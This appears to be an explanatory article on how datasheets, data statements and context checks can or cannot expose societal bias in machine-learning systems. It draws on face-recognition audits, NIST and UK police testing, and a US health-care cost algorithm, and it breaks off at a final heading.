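# Can training-data documentation and fitness-for-context checks catch societal bias before deployment?

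## Datasheets, data statements, context checks and the kinds of bias they look for

Dataset documentation is a structured written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains, how people made it and what it is fit for. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups, mostly in the United States, proposed standard forms for documenting machine-learning data. One aim was to help developers find societal bias, meaning a systematic disadvantage that a model imposes on a social group through worse accuracy, worse treatment or demeaning associations. A companion practice is the fitness-for-context check, in which someone compares the training data or the finished model with the people and place the model is meant to serve. Some developers do both by choice, and others because a law requires it.

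Documentation and context checks are both meant to catch bias before release. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that the biases then known in commercial systems had been discovered only after release, when the people affected reported them. A few pages of documentation that warned the developer beforehand would offer protection for little effort. Whether documentation can do that depends a good deal on how the bias got into the model.

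### Where bias gets in

A bank that wants a model to judge loan applications gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds some features (income, job history, postcode) and a label, the recorded right answer, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm goes through the records many times, computes the model's guess at each label from the features, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the guesses come closer to the labels on average. The bank can then use the model to guess from a new applicant's features whether they will repay. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes this as forecasting the future from past answers, and warns that those answers may carry bias, often unintentionally.

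The procedure reduces the average error, with no separate requirement for accuracy on any particular group. If one group makes up 2% of past borrowers, mistakes about that group barely change the average, and the model may apply the majority's patterns to people they do not fit. The group is underrepresented if its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the population the model will serve.

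Labels can be wrong even when every group is represented in the right proportion. Suppose the bank has no repayment records and uses its loan officers' old decisions as the right answers. If the officers turned down sound applicants from one part of town, the model will learn to do the same, and it will still do well in testing because the test labels contain the same mistakes. More data from the same source won't remove this label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong in a direction that disadvantages one group. Repayment records would be better, but they are incomplete because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

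The choice of features can also introduce bias. Deleting race from the records achieves little if the city is segregated and the postcode stays in, because the postcode is then a proxy, a feature from which the model can infer race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), describes how a model can also favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that approval rates are equal but individuals face different rules depending on their group.

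Finally, data that suits one place may be wrong for another. A model that works for salaried city borrowers may misjudge farmers even when every record in its training data is correct.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) uses three categories of bias that Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum developed in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from design decisions that looked neutral. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a context it wasn't designed for. The paper's example of pre-existing bias is a program for scoring the sentiment of reviews, which rated Mexican restaurants too low because the word "Mexican" tended to appear near negative words in the general web text used to build the program's word representations. Knowing where that text came from was important in working out the cause, but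 somebody had already noticed the skew, so the example doesn't show that documentation can warn of bias in advance.

### The datasheet and the data statement

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same for data. Its datasheet is a list of questions in seven sections that roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life. The dataset's makers are meant to read all the questions before collecting any data and answer them as they work.

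*Motivation* covers why the makers created the dataset, whether they had a specific task in mind, on whose behalf they worked and who paid.

*Composition* is the longest section. Its questions cover what each instance represents, how many instances there are, whether each has a label, and whether anything is missing and why. The makers also state whether the dataset is complete or a sample from something larger and, if it is a sample, whether it is representative and how they verified that. For data about people, they state whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender, and how each is distributed. Underrepresentation would show up in that answer, and an honest datasheet from the bank would report the 2% there.

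*Collection process* covers whether the data were observed directly, reported by the subjects, or inferred from other data. The dataset's makers also state the collection period, the sampling strategy, who collected the data and how much they were paid, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it.

*Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* records what the makers changed or removed and whether the raw data survive.

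The *Uses* section covers what people have already done with the dataset and which tasks nobody should use it for. It also contains the one question directly about bias, which is whether future users need to know anything about the dataset's composition or collection to avoid treating groups unfairly, for example through stereotyping or poorer service.

*Distribution* and *maintenance* are mostly housekeeping (licences, export controls, hosting, updates), although the erratum is where a fault found later ought to turn up.

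Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. When they tried drafts with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were grouped in a separate section. Gebru and colleagues dropped that section and spread its questions among the factual ones, where teams were more likely to answer them.

Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity (that a recorded quantity measures what it stands for), though its answers may be enough to expose a failure of construct validity. In a case of label bias, "The label is the loan officer's decision" is a true and complete answer, but the reader still has to see what is wrong with using that decision as the label. Gebru and colleagues add that dataset makers cannot foresee every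 use, and that finding bias often requires demographic labels the makers do not have, sometimes for privacy reasons.

Bender and Friedman designed data statements more narrowly, for datasets of text and speech, and modelled them on how psychologists and doctors describe study participants. The long form has nine fields, and the short form is a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that only use the dataset. One of their two worked examples covers about 19,000 tweets that annotators had labelled for hate speech.

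| Field | What the writer records | The hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts, and why these | Tweets containing contentious terms, many of them suggested in feminist Facebook groups, plus the timelines of some prolific users of those terms |
| Language variety | A standard language tag and a description in prose | English; at least mainstream Australian and US varieties, otherwise unknown |
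| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, class, number of speakers, disordered speech | More than 1,500 accounts; nobody asked the speakers; most are probably white, on the curators' impression |
| Annotator demographic | The same kind of facts about those who applied the labels, and their training | 1,065 crowdworkers, known only by country; 16 experts, 13 of them women and most of them Danish speakers |
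| Speech situation | Time, place, spontaneity, intended audience | April 2013 to December 2015; about 23% reacted to one Australian cooking show |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mostly about Islam; sexist ones mostly about the show or from people denying that they were sexist |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio and video | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else of relevance | Not applicable |
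| Provenance appendix | Data statements of any source datasets | Not applicable |

From this, someone planning a general hate-speech filter would see that the racism in these examples is largely hostility to Muslims, and might doubt that the filter would recognise much else. Bender and Friedman likewise point out that the search terms shaped the kinds of hate speech in the dataset and how far anything built on it will generalise. As with most text from the web, little is known about the speakers, and Bender and Friedman argue that admitting this is informative too. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) make it a rule, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, that writers should state outright what they do not know. For missing demographics, they recommend published surveys of the relevant population over software that guesses gender from names.

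*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a 2020 workshop at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for their own datasets. The workshop and a comparison with datasheets led to the data statement growing from nine fields to fifteen, with additions such as limitations and preprocessing. The 2024 guide adds distribution and maintenance, for a total of seventeen, which brings the data statement somewhat closer to the datasheet. Both groups of designers want people to write these documents by hand, because they expect part of the benefit to come from dataset makers having to think about the data, and automation would remove that.

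The other common formats differ mainly in subject and length. Mitchell and colleagues' model card describes the trained model in a page or two, including its measured performance for each group and for combinations of groups. They accept that the section on training data may be impossible to fill in. *Data Cards*, by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, presents a format developed with 12 teams at a large technology company. It arranges 31 themes so that readers with different expertise can stop at the depth they need. Holland and colleagues' nutrition label is partly computed. One of its seven modules correlates a column of the dataset with outside data such as the census, which could expose a proxy that the dataset's makers hadn't thought to mention. In the second version, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), the reader picks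 an intended use and gets the relevant warnings. Of these formats, this comes closest to a context check, but the label's builders need access to the data and can only write warnings for uses they have thought of.

### Comparing training with deployment

A fitness-for-context check compares the distribution of the training data with that of the people the model will be used on, to see whether they are the same or close enough for the purpose. Let X be a person's features, Y the outcome and G the person's group. The training data come from a joint distribution P_train(X, Y, G), which gives the probability of every combination of the three, and the people the model will be used on come from P_deploy(X, Y, G). Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. Evaluators can look for it by comparing a description of the training data with a description of the deployment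 context, or by testing actual records from the deployment site.

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y, G) = P(X, G) × P(Y | X, G)

The factor P(X, G) is the mix of people. If only this mix differs between training and deployment, as when a model trained on city borrowers is used at a rural branch, statisticians call the difference covariate shift. The model then has to make predictions about kinds of people who were rare in its training data, though what was true of them there is still true.

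Label shift occurs when the rate of outcomes, P(Y), changes but the characteristics of people with each outcome stay the same. Suppose 80% of borrowers who default had missed a bill the year before, compared with 10% of those who repay. Where one borrower in ten defaults, someone who missed a bill has a 47% chance of default. Where one in fifty defaults, that chance is 14%. A model that uses the 47% figure in the second place will refuse many applicants who would have repaid, and if missed bills are more common in one group, that group will bear most of these refusals.

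The relation between features and outcomes, P(Y | X, G), can change as well, which usually goes by the name of concept shift. Irregular income may foretell default among office workers and mean nothing among farmers who get paid at harvest. (The categories overlap. In the example of the missed bills the relation changed too, as a consequence of the change in the rate.)

Some of these differences are easier to see on paper than others. The mix of people is the easiest, since a datasheet can give it for the training data and a census or the branch's own files can give it for the site. Comparing the rate of outcomes requires one more number from each side. Detecting a change in the relation generally requires site records that include outcomes, and these may not exist before launch. A description alone can at most give a reader reason to suspect such a change.

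Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopting a system that a university hospital in the US Upper Midwest built to detect disease outbreaks from tweets. The system performs badly in Abuja because a third-party component for recognising English, trained on highly edited American and British text, rejects most local tweets as not English. If the component had come with a data statement, the hospital's IT staff could have compared it with the local tweets, suspected a mismatch and asked for a replacement. Because the case is hypothetical, it shows only how a data statement could help. It is also a favourable case, because the mismatch was in the variety of language, which data statements describe. Even so, someone would have had to be willing to look up the documentation for a single component of the system.

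A match between the two distributions does not rule out bias. If the loan officers at the new branch share the prejudices of those who supplied the labels, the recorded data from the two places will match and pass the check. The check compares only the recorded Y, so it cannot detect a gap between the recorded Y and the truth. A context check is therefore suited to finding emergent bias but can miss pre-existing bias. A mismatch may also be harmless if the model has learned a relation that holds for everybody. Finding out whether the model disadvantages a group requires measuring how it treats that group.

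A common measure is the true positive rate: of the people who really are positive cases, the share that the model flags as such. In symbols, with Ŷ for the model's output, the rate for group g is

TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

and the fairness gap between two groups is the difference between their rates. Suppose the bank tries its model on 120 past borrowers who all repaid, 100 from a larger group and 20 from a smaller one. The model approves 90 of the 100 and 12 of the 20. The rates are 90% and 60%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The overall rate, 102 out of 120 or 85%, gives no hint of it. Finding such gaps is the purpose of subgroup testing, which means measuring errors separately for each social group.

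Underrepresentation does harm in training and also makes bias harder to measure afterwards. A simple 95% interval for that 30-point gap runs from about 8 to 52 points. If the smaller group had only five repaying borrowers and the model approved three of them, the estimate would still be 30 points, but the interval would run from about −13 to 73, so the data would be compatible with no gap. Ferrara finds that standard audits often flag small groups because of noise and miss real disparities in large groups because they apply a fixed threshold. The thesis proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify a range of results where the data are inconclusive.

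The choice of groups also matters, because testing by sex and by race separately can miss bias against Black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for the factory, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model could similarly pass both tests while performing poorly for Black women.

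Equal true positive rates are one standard among several. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Calibration requires that a given score mean the same chance of repaying in every group. When groups repay at different rates, a model cannot meet both equalized odds and calibration except in very special cases, a result that Ferrara credits to two independent proofs, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. A developer who writes "tested for bias" therefore tells the reader little without also naming the measure and the groups.

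### What a document can settle

The statements that go into a datasheet look alike on the page, but they rest on different kinds of support.

Anyone who holds a dataset can check some of its properties by calculating them, such as the number of records, the share with missing values, the rate of positive labels and the correlation between postcode and income. They can also calculate the share of each group if the dataset has a column for it. Most text and image datasets from the web have no such column, so the share has to be estimated or guessed.

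Other entries rest on the makers' word, because only the makers can supply them. A reader cannot learn from the files why these people were chosen, what instructions the annotators had, which records were thrown away or whether the label records a repayment or a loan officer's opinion. Documentation adds the most information in these entries, but they are also the hardest for a reader to verify. Pushkarna and colleagues draw a similar line between a dataset's computable attributes and the "unobservable" decisions behind it. In their experience, the questions about decisions were the hardest to answer, and producers who were unsure sometimes wrote "N/A".

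The remaining claims, such as "suitable for lending decisions nationwide", are test-only, meaning that only running a trained model can settle them. The datasheet's question about unfair treatment calls for claims of this kind, and any answer given before a model exists is a forecast. Two teams can train on the same file and get different gaps between groups, because the gaps also depend on the features they keep, the algorithm, and the cutoff score for approval. A model card can report the results of such a test, but only for the groups and data that the testers chose.

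Most of the biases in question therefore have some trace in the countable or attested claims, while the harm itself is a test-only matter. How often a reader can get from the trace to the harm is something to settle case by case, by asking the same three questions of each:

1. What would the document or the check have contained, if somebody had done it competently at the time?
2. Could a reader have inferred the bias from that? The reader to imagine is one who does not yet know the answer, because almost any datasheet looks like a warning in hindsight.
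3. What did in fact reveal the bias, and did that happen before or after the system was in use?

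## Image datasets made mostly of lighter-skinned faces and Western scenes

Documentation is most likely to warn of bias when a dataset has too few examples of some group, because a simple count will show the shortage. Photographs are convenient for testing this because anyone can count faces by skin tone and sex, or household scenes by country, and guess that a model will do worst on the rarest groups. For faces, they can also compare that guess with the results of a well-known audit.

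### Counting faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began with two benchmarks, which are shared test collections that developers use to measure accuracy. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, held photographs of 500 public figures. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for guessing gender and age, had 2,194 subjects who were clear enough to label.

Neither IJB-A nor Adience came with skin-tone labels, so one of the two researchers assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use. The researchers called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of IJB-A.

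IJB-A's creators tried to avoid this kind of skew. They sought geographic diversity and did not use face-detection software to pick the images, since a detector that misses certain faces would have left those faces out of the dataset. A datasheet for IJB-A could truthfully have described it as the most geographically diverse set of faces then available. It would have reported that only 4.4% of the faces were of darker-skinned women only if the creators had thought to count by skin tone and sex together and had paid someone to label the images. The datasheet question about subpopulations lets a dataset's creators choose which groups to count.

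### What the audit measured

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a dataset with enough people in every group to test how real products performed. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the dataset, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

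In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that labelled a face as male or female. The table gives the share of each group that each program mislabelled.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

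The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which could have affected the error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and of comparable resolution and the 437 members included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and made no mistakes on anyone else, a gap that picture quality cannot account for much of. Official portraits are also easy to classify because the light is even and the face is turned to the camera, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots.

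These figures describe products from 2017 and concern guessing a person's sex, not recognising who the person is. They are still useful as a record of how a gap escaped notice.

### How the average hid it

Suppose a program is wrong about 34.7% of darker women and 1% of everyone else. On a benchmark where darker women are 4.4% of the faces, the average error is

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.956 × 1% ≈ 1.5% + 1.0% = 2.5%

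The developer sees 97.5% accuracy, or a 2.5% error rate, and has no reason to look further. On the parliamentary portraits, where darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the people, the same program would have an average error rate of about 8.2%, only because the test includes a different mix of people.

Subgroup testing would have exposed the problem even on the old benchmark. Darker women made up 4.4% of its 500 people, or 22 people. A program that fails on eight of them has an error rate of 36%, and even the low end of a simple 95% confidence interval, about 16%, is far above 1%. So the lack of labels identifying darker women was perhaps a bigger obstacle than their small number.

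The composition of a benchmark can give readers good reason to distrust a reported accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru make this point about Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photos that earlier researchers had estimated to be 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A face-recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. Someone who knew the composition could reasonably doubt that the score held for Black women, but could not tell from the composition alone whether the system was worse for them.

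### Weddings, soap and straw mats

A similar problem arises with the countries that images come from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections that developers have used to train many image classifiers. They concluded that neither may be geographically diverse enough to represent the developing world. They also compared the likelihood that a classifier trained on Open Images gave to the label "bridegroom" for wedding photographs from several countries. The classifier recognised grooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

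Shankar and colleagues place little blame on the people who built the datasets, who had particular purposes in mind. The problem arose when others used the data for something else. This is emergent bias, a term Bender and Friedman borrow. A table of countries in a datasheet would have been a fair warning of it, because a developer planning a photo app for Ethiopia could have checked whether the table listed that country.

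Two years later, DeVries and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* They gave six object-recognition systems photographs of ordinary household items from Dollar Street, a collection that covers homes around the world and lists each household's income. All six did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for items photographed in the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

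A reader with a table of countries would have guessed the direction of the second result. The first result is harder to predict from that table, because a country has both rich and poor homes and web photographs rarely come with the household's income. The table also doesn't show which objects a system will have trouble recognizing. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap partly to objects that look different from place to place, such as dish soap, and partly to familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

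Later researchers have added that missing detail to Dollar Street by hand. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the photographs with three typical images of the same kind of object and recorded whether each differed in features such as pose, size, style and what was blocking the view. The *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) deals with a different problem, that some of the labels fit badly. For example, Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" if the household sleeps on it. The researchers kept the topic, added a description of its function ("object used for sleeping") and recorded the usual name of the pictured object.

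If a classifier answers "mat" when the recorded answer is "bed", it is not obvious that the classifier is wrong. More photographs from poor households would not resolve this, because somebody first has to decide what the right answer is. Part of what looks like underrepresentation may therefore be a problem with the categories, and counting photographs by country would not distinguish the two.

### From the count to the errors

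In practice, a reader could have learned nothing about the face programs from composition alone, because the makeup of their training data was not public. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did not say what data they had trained on, and none of their documentation gave results on existing gender benchmarks. Buolamwini and Gebru had the composition of two benchmarks, and learned the rest by auditing the programs.

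If the vendors' training data had resembled those benchmarks, a reader might have predicted higher error rates for rarer groups. In IJB-A, the groups from most common to rarest are lighter men, lighter women, darker men (16.0%) and darker women. Microsoft's and IBM's error rates rise in that order, but Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. With Adience, the prediction fails for all three programs. Darker men are the rarest group there (6.4%), yet every program made far more mistakes on darker women.

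A reader with the right count might have guessed that darker women were at risk, though a slightly different count would have made darker men the main concern. Neither count would have let a reader predict that the error rate for darker women would be 21% in one product and 35% in another. To explain the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin tone may stand in for facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which nobody outside the companies could check.

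Other evidence also suggests that a dataset's composition matters. Earlier research found that face-recognition systems from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces, and systems from Asian countries on Asian faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from many vendors, distinguishes between false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of one person, and false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false negatives depend heavily on the picture, for instance on whether the lighting underexposes dark skin. False positives differ between groups even when every picture is good, and a shortage of a group in the training images is one possible cause.

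A shortage of African faces in training data does not seem to fully explain why face-recognition models are less accurate on them. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues trained models on many different mixes of four groups and measured accuracy on each group separately. With equal amounts of data from each group, accuracy was 67.0% on African faces and 75.8% on Caucasian faces, a gap of 8.9 points. With twice as much African data as data from any other group, accuracy on African faces rose to 68.7%, but accuracy on Caucasian faces also rose, leaving a gap of 8.1 points. Across the mixes, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% on African faces and between about 75% and 77% on Caucasian faces.

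This is a good reason not to accept "the training data are balanced" as evidence of equal treatment. It is weaker evidence about the effect of having too few images of a group. The imbalances tested were fairly mild, with no group far below a fifth of the data, whereas darker women were under a twentieth of IJB-A. The models were also much less accurate than commercial ones. A severe shortage could still do a lot of harm, and the remaining gap could come from the photographs, the test or the way the models learn.

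### Official tests in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, but differences between demographic groups have persisted. NIST's 2019 study found them in most of the algorithms it tested. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that they remained in the September 2026 results, although the order of the leading vendors had changed.

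The size of these differences depends very much on the product. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, covers searches of one face against a large gallery of stored faces. In one example, the false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the Eastern European rate, and in a third example the rate is no more than three times the Eastern European one.

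NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur within a person's own group and grow in proportion to its size, dividing each ratio by the group's size relative to the Eastern European group roughly corrects for this. The ratio for East Asian women then falls from 200 to about 60, and the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. The two groups are therefore in a similar position, despite the large gap between the raw ratios. A description of the training data could not include this context, because the gallery belongs to whoever runs the system.

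British police use of face search is a fuller example of how such a gap is discovered. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs. Face search was added to the national database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, with software from the vendor Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned an independent test of the software in winter 2023.

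The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software with photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, which it mixed into a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures. The gallery had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people of each sex, so its composition could not have produced the differences. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only matches that score at or above a threshold the operator sets. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives the results at several thresholds. The first row of the table below shows the share of people in the gallery whom the software found. The other rows show the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still returned a match.

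| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

With no threshold at all, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A buyer who asked only about accuracy would have been delighted. At 0.8, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. (The often-quoted ratio of 100 between Asian and white people is shaky because the white rate rests on almost no errors, but the difference itself is well beyond chance.)

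Someone reading a datasheet probably could not have predicted the results in this table. A count of faces by ethnicity might have prompted a worry about Black people in general. At a threshold of 0.8, though, nearly all the excess fell on Black women, while Black men had a rate of 0.4%. The gap disappears at 0.9, but the software then misses about one match in twelve. The National Physical Laboratory measured this without any account of what Cognitec had trained the software on.

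The laboratory also worked out who would turn up as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for all six groups, 37% of these candidates would be Black women. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, the figure would be 9%, and white men would be the largest group, at 29%. The choice of whom to search for can thus affect people more than the algorithm's bias does. The bias can still harm a Black woman whose picture is in the database, but a check on the software alone would misjudge the burden on each group.

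The Home Office has since bought replacement software from another vendor, Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory tested on the same pictures. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the software made no errors of either kind, and so had no gap between groups, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a much stricter threshold, it found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. The result is encouraging, but the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and the laboratory notes that poorer pictures may need a different threshold. Results are also specific to the software version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec says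 the upgrades in between had greatly reduced the bias.

Testing revealed the gap, but only ten years after the search tool went into service. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the matter only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects.

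In the United States, some evidence has come from the people affected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition as of March 2026. It also reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system produced more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, but customers had already been accused and searched.

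A better algorithm helps only once police forces install it. After the laboratory's findings, a UK Parliament committee wrote to the government to ask whether forces outside a pilot were still using the old one. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, which required further enquiries before they acted on it.

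## A health-care algorithm trained on costs instead of illness

A dataset can contain plenty of people from every group and still produce a biased model if the label is wrong. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict which patients would cost the most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

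### What the score decided

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type together score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm discussed here was one of the largest.

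At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them. The algorithm calculated the score from the age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs in the previous year's insurance claims. The developer had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

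Spending seemed a reasonable choice. Databases don't record need directly, but insurers record spending for everyone, and sicker people cost more on average. The programmes were also partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

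### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. If the score measures need, then patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race. With H for health and R for the score, that means

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

The researchers measured health by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not only due to how doctors enter diagnoses.

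The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared patients' costs instead of their health. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The algorithm was predicting cost, as it was trained to do, for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to obstacles such as transport and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but don't estimate how much each contributes.

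To measure how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm probably couldn't raise the share that much, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance.

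### Changing only the label

A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the same two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same features and method but different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

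| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Since only the label differed, it must account for the near doubling in the last column. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs.

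Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer afterward, and it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Together, they then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a statement on the study's release, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company thanked the researchers for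 confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". It added that the score was only one of many things to consider, and that the most important was doctors' knowledge of their patients. An industry analyst also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

The study suggests that doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

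It took outside researchers with an unusual set of records to reveal the bias, and by then hospitals across the country were using the algorithm.

### What a composition table would have shown

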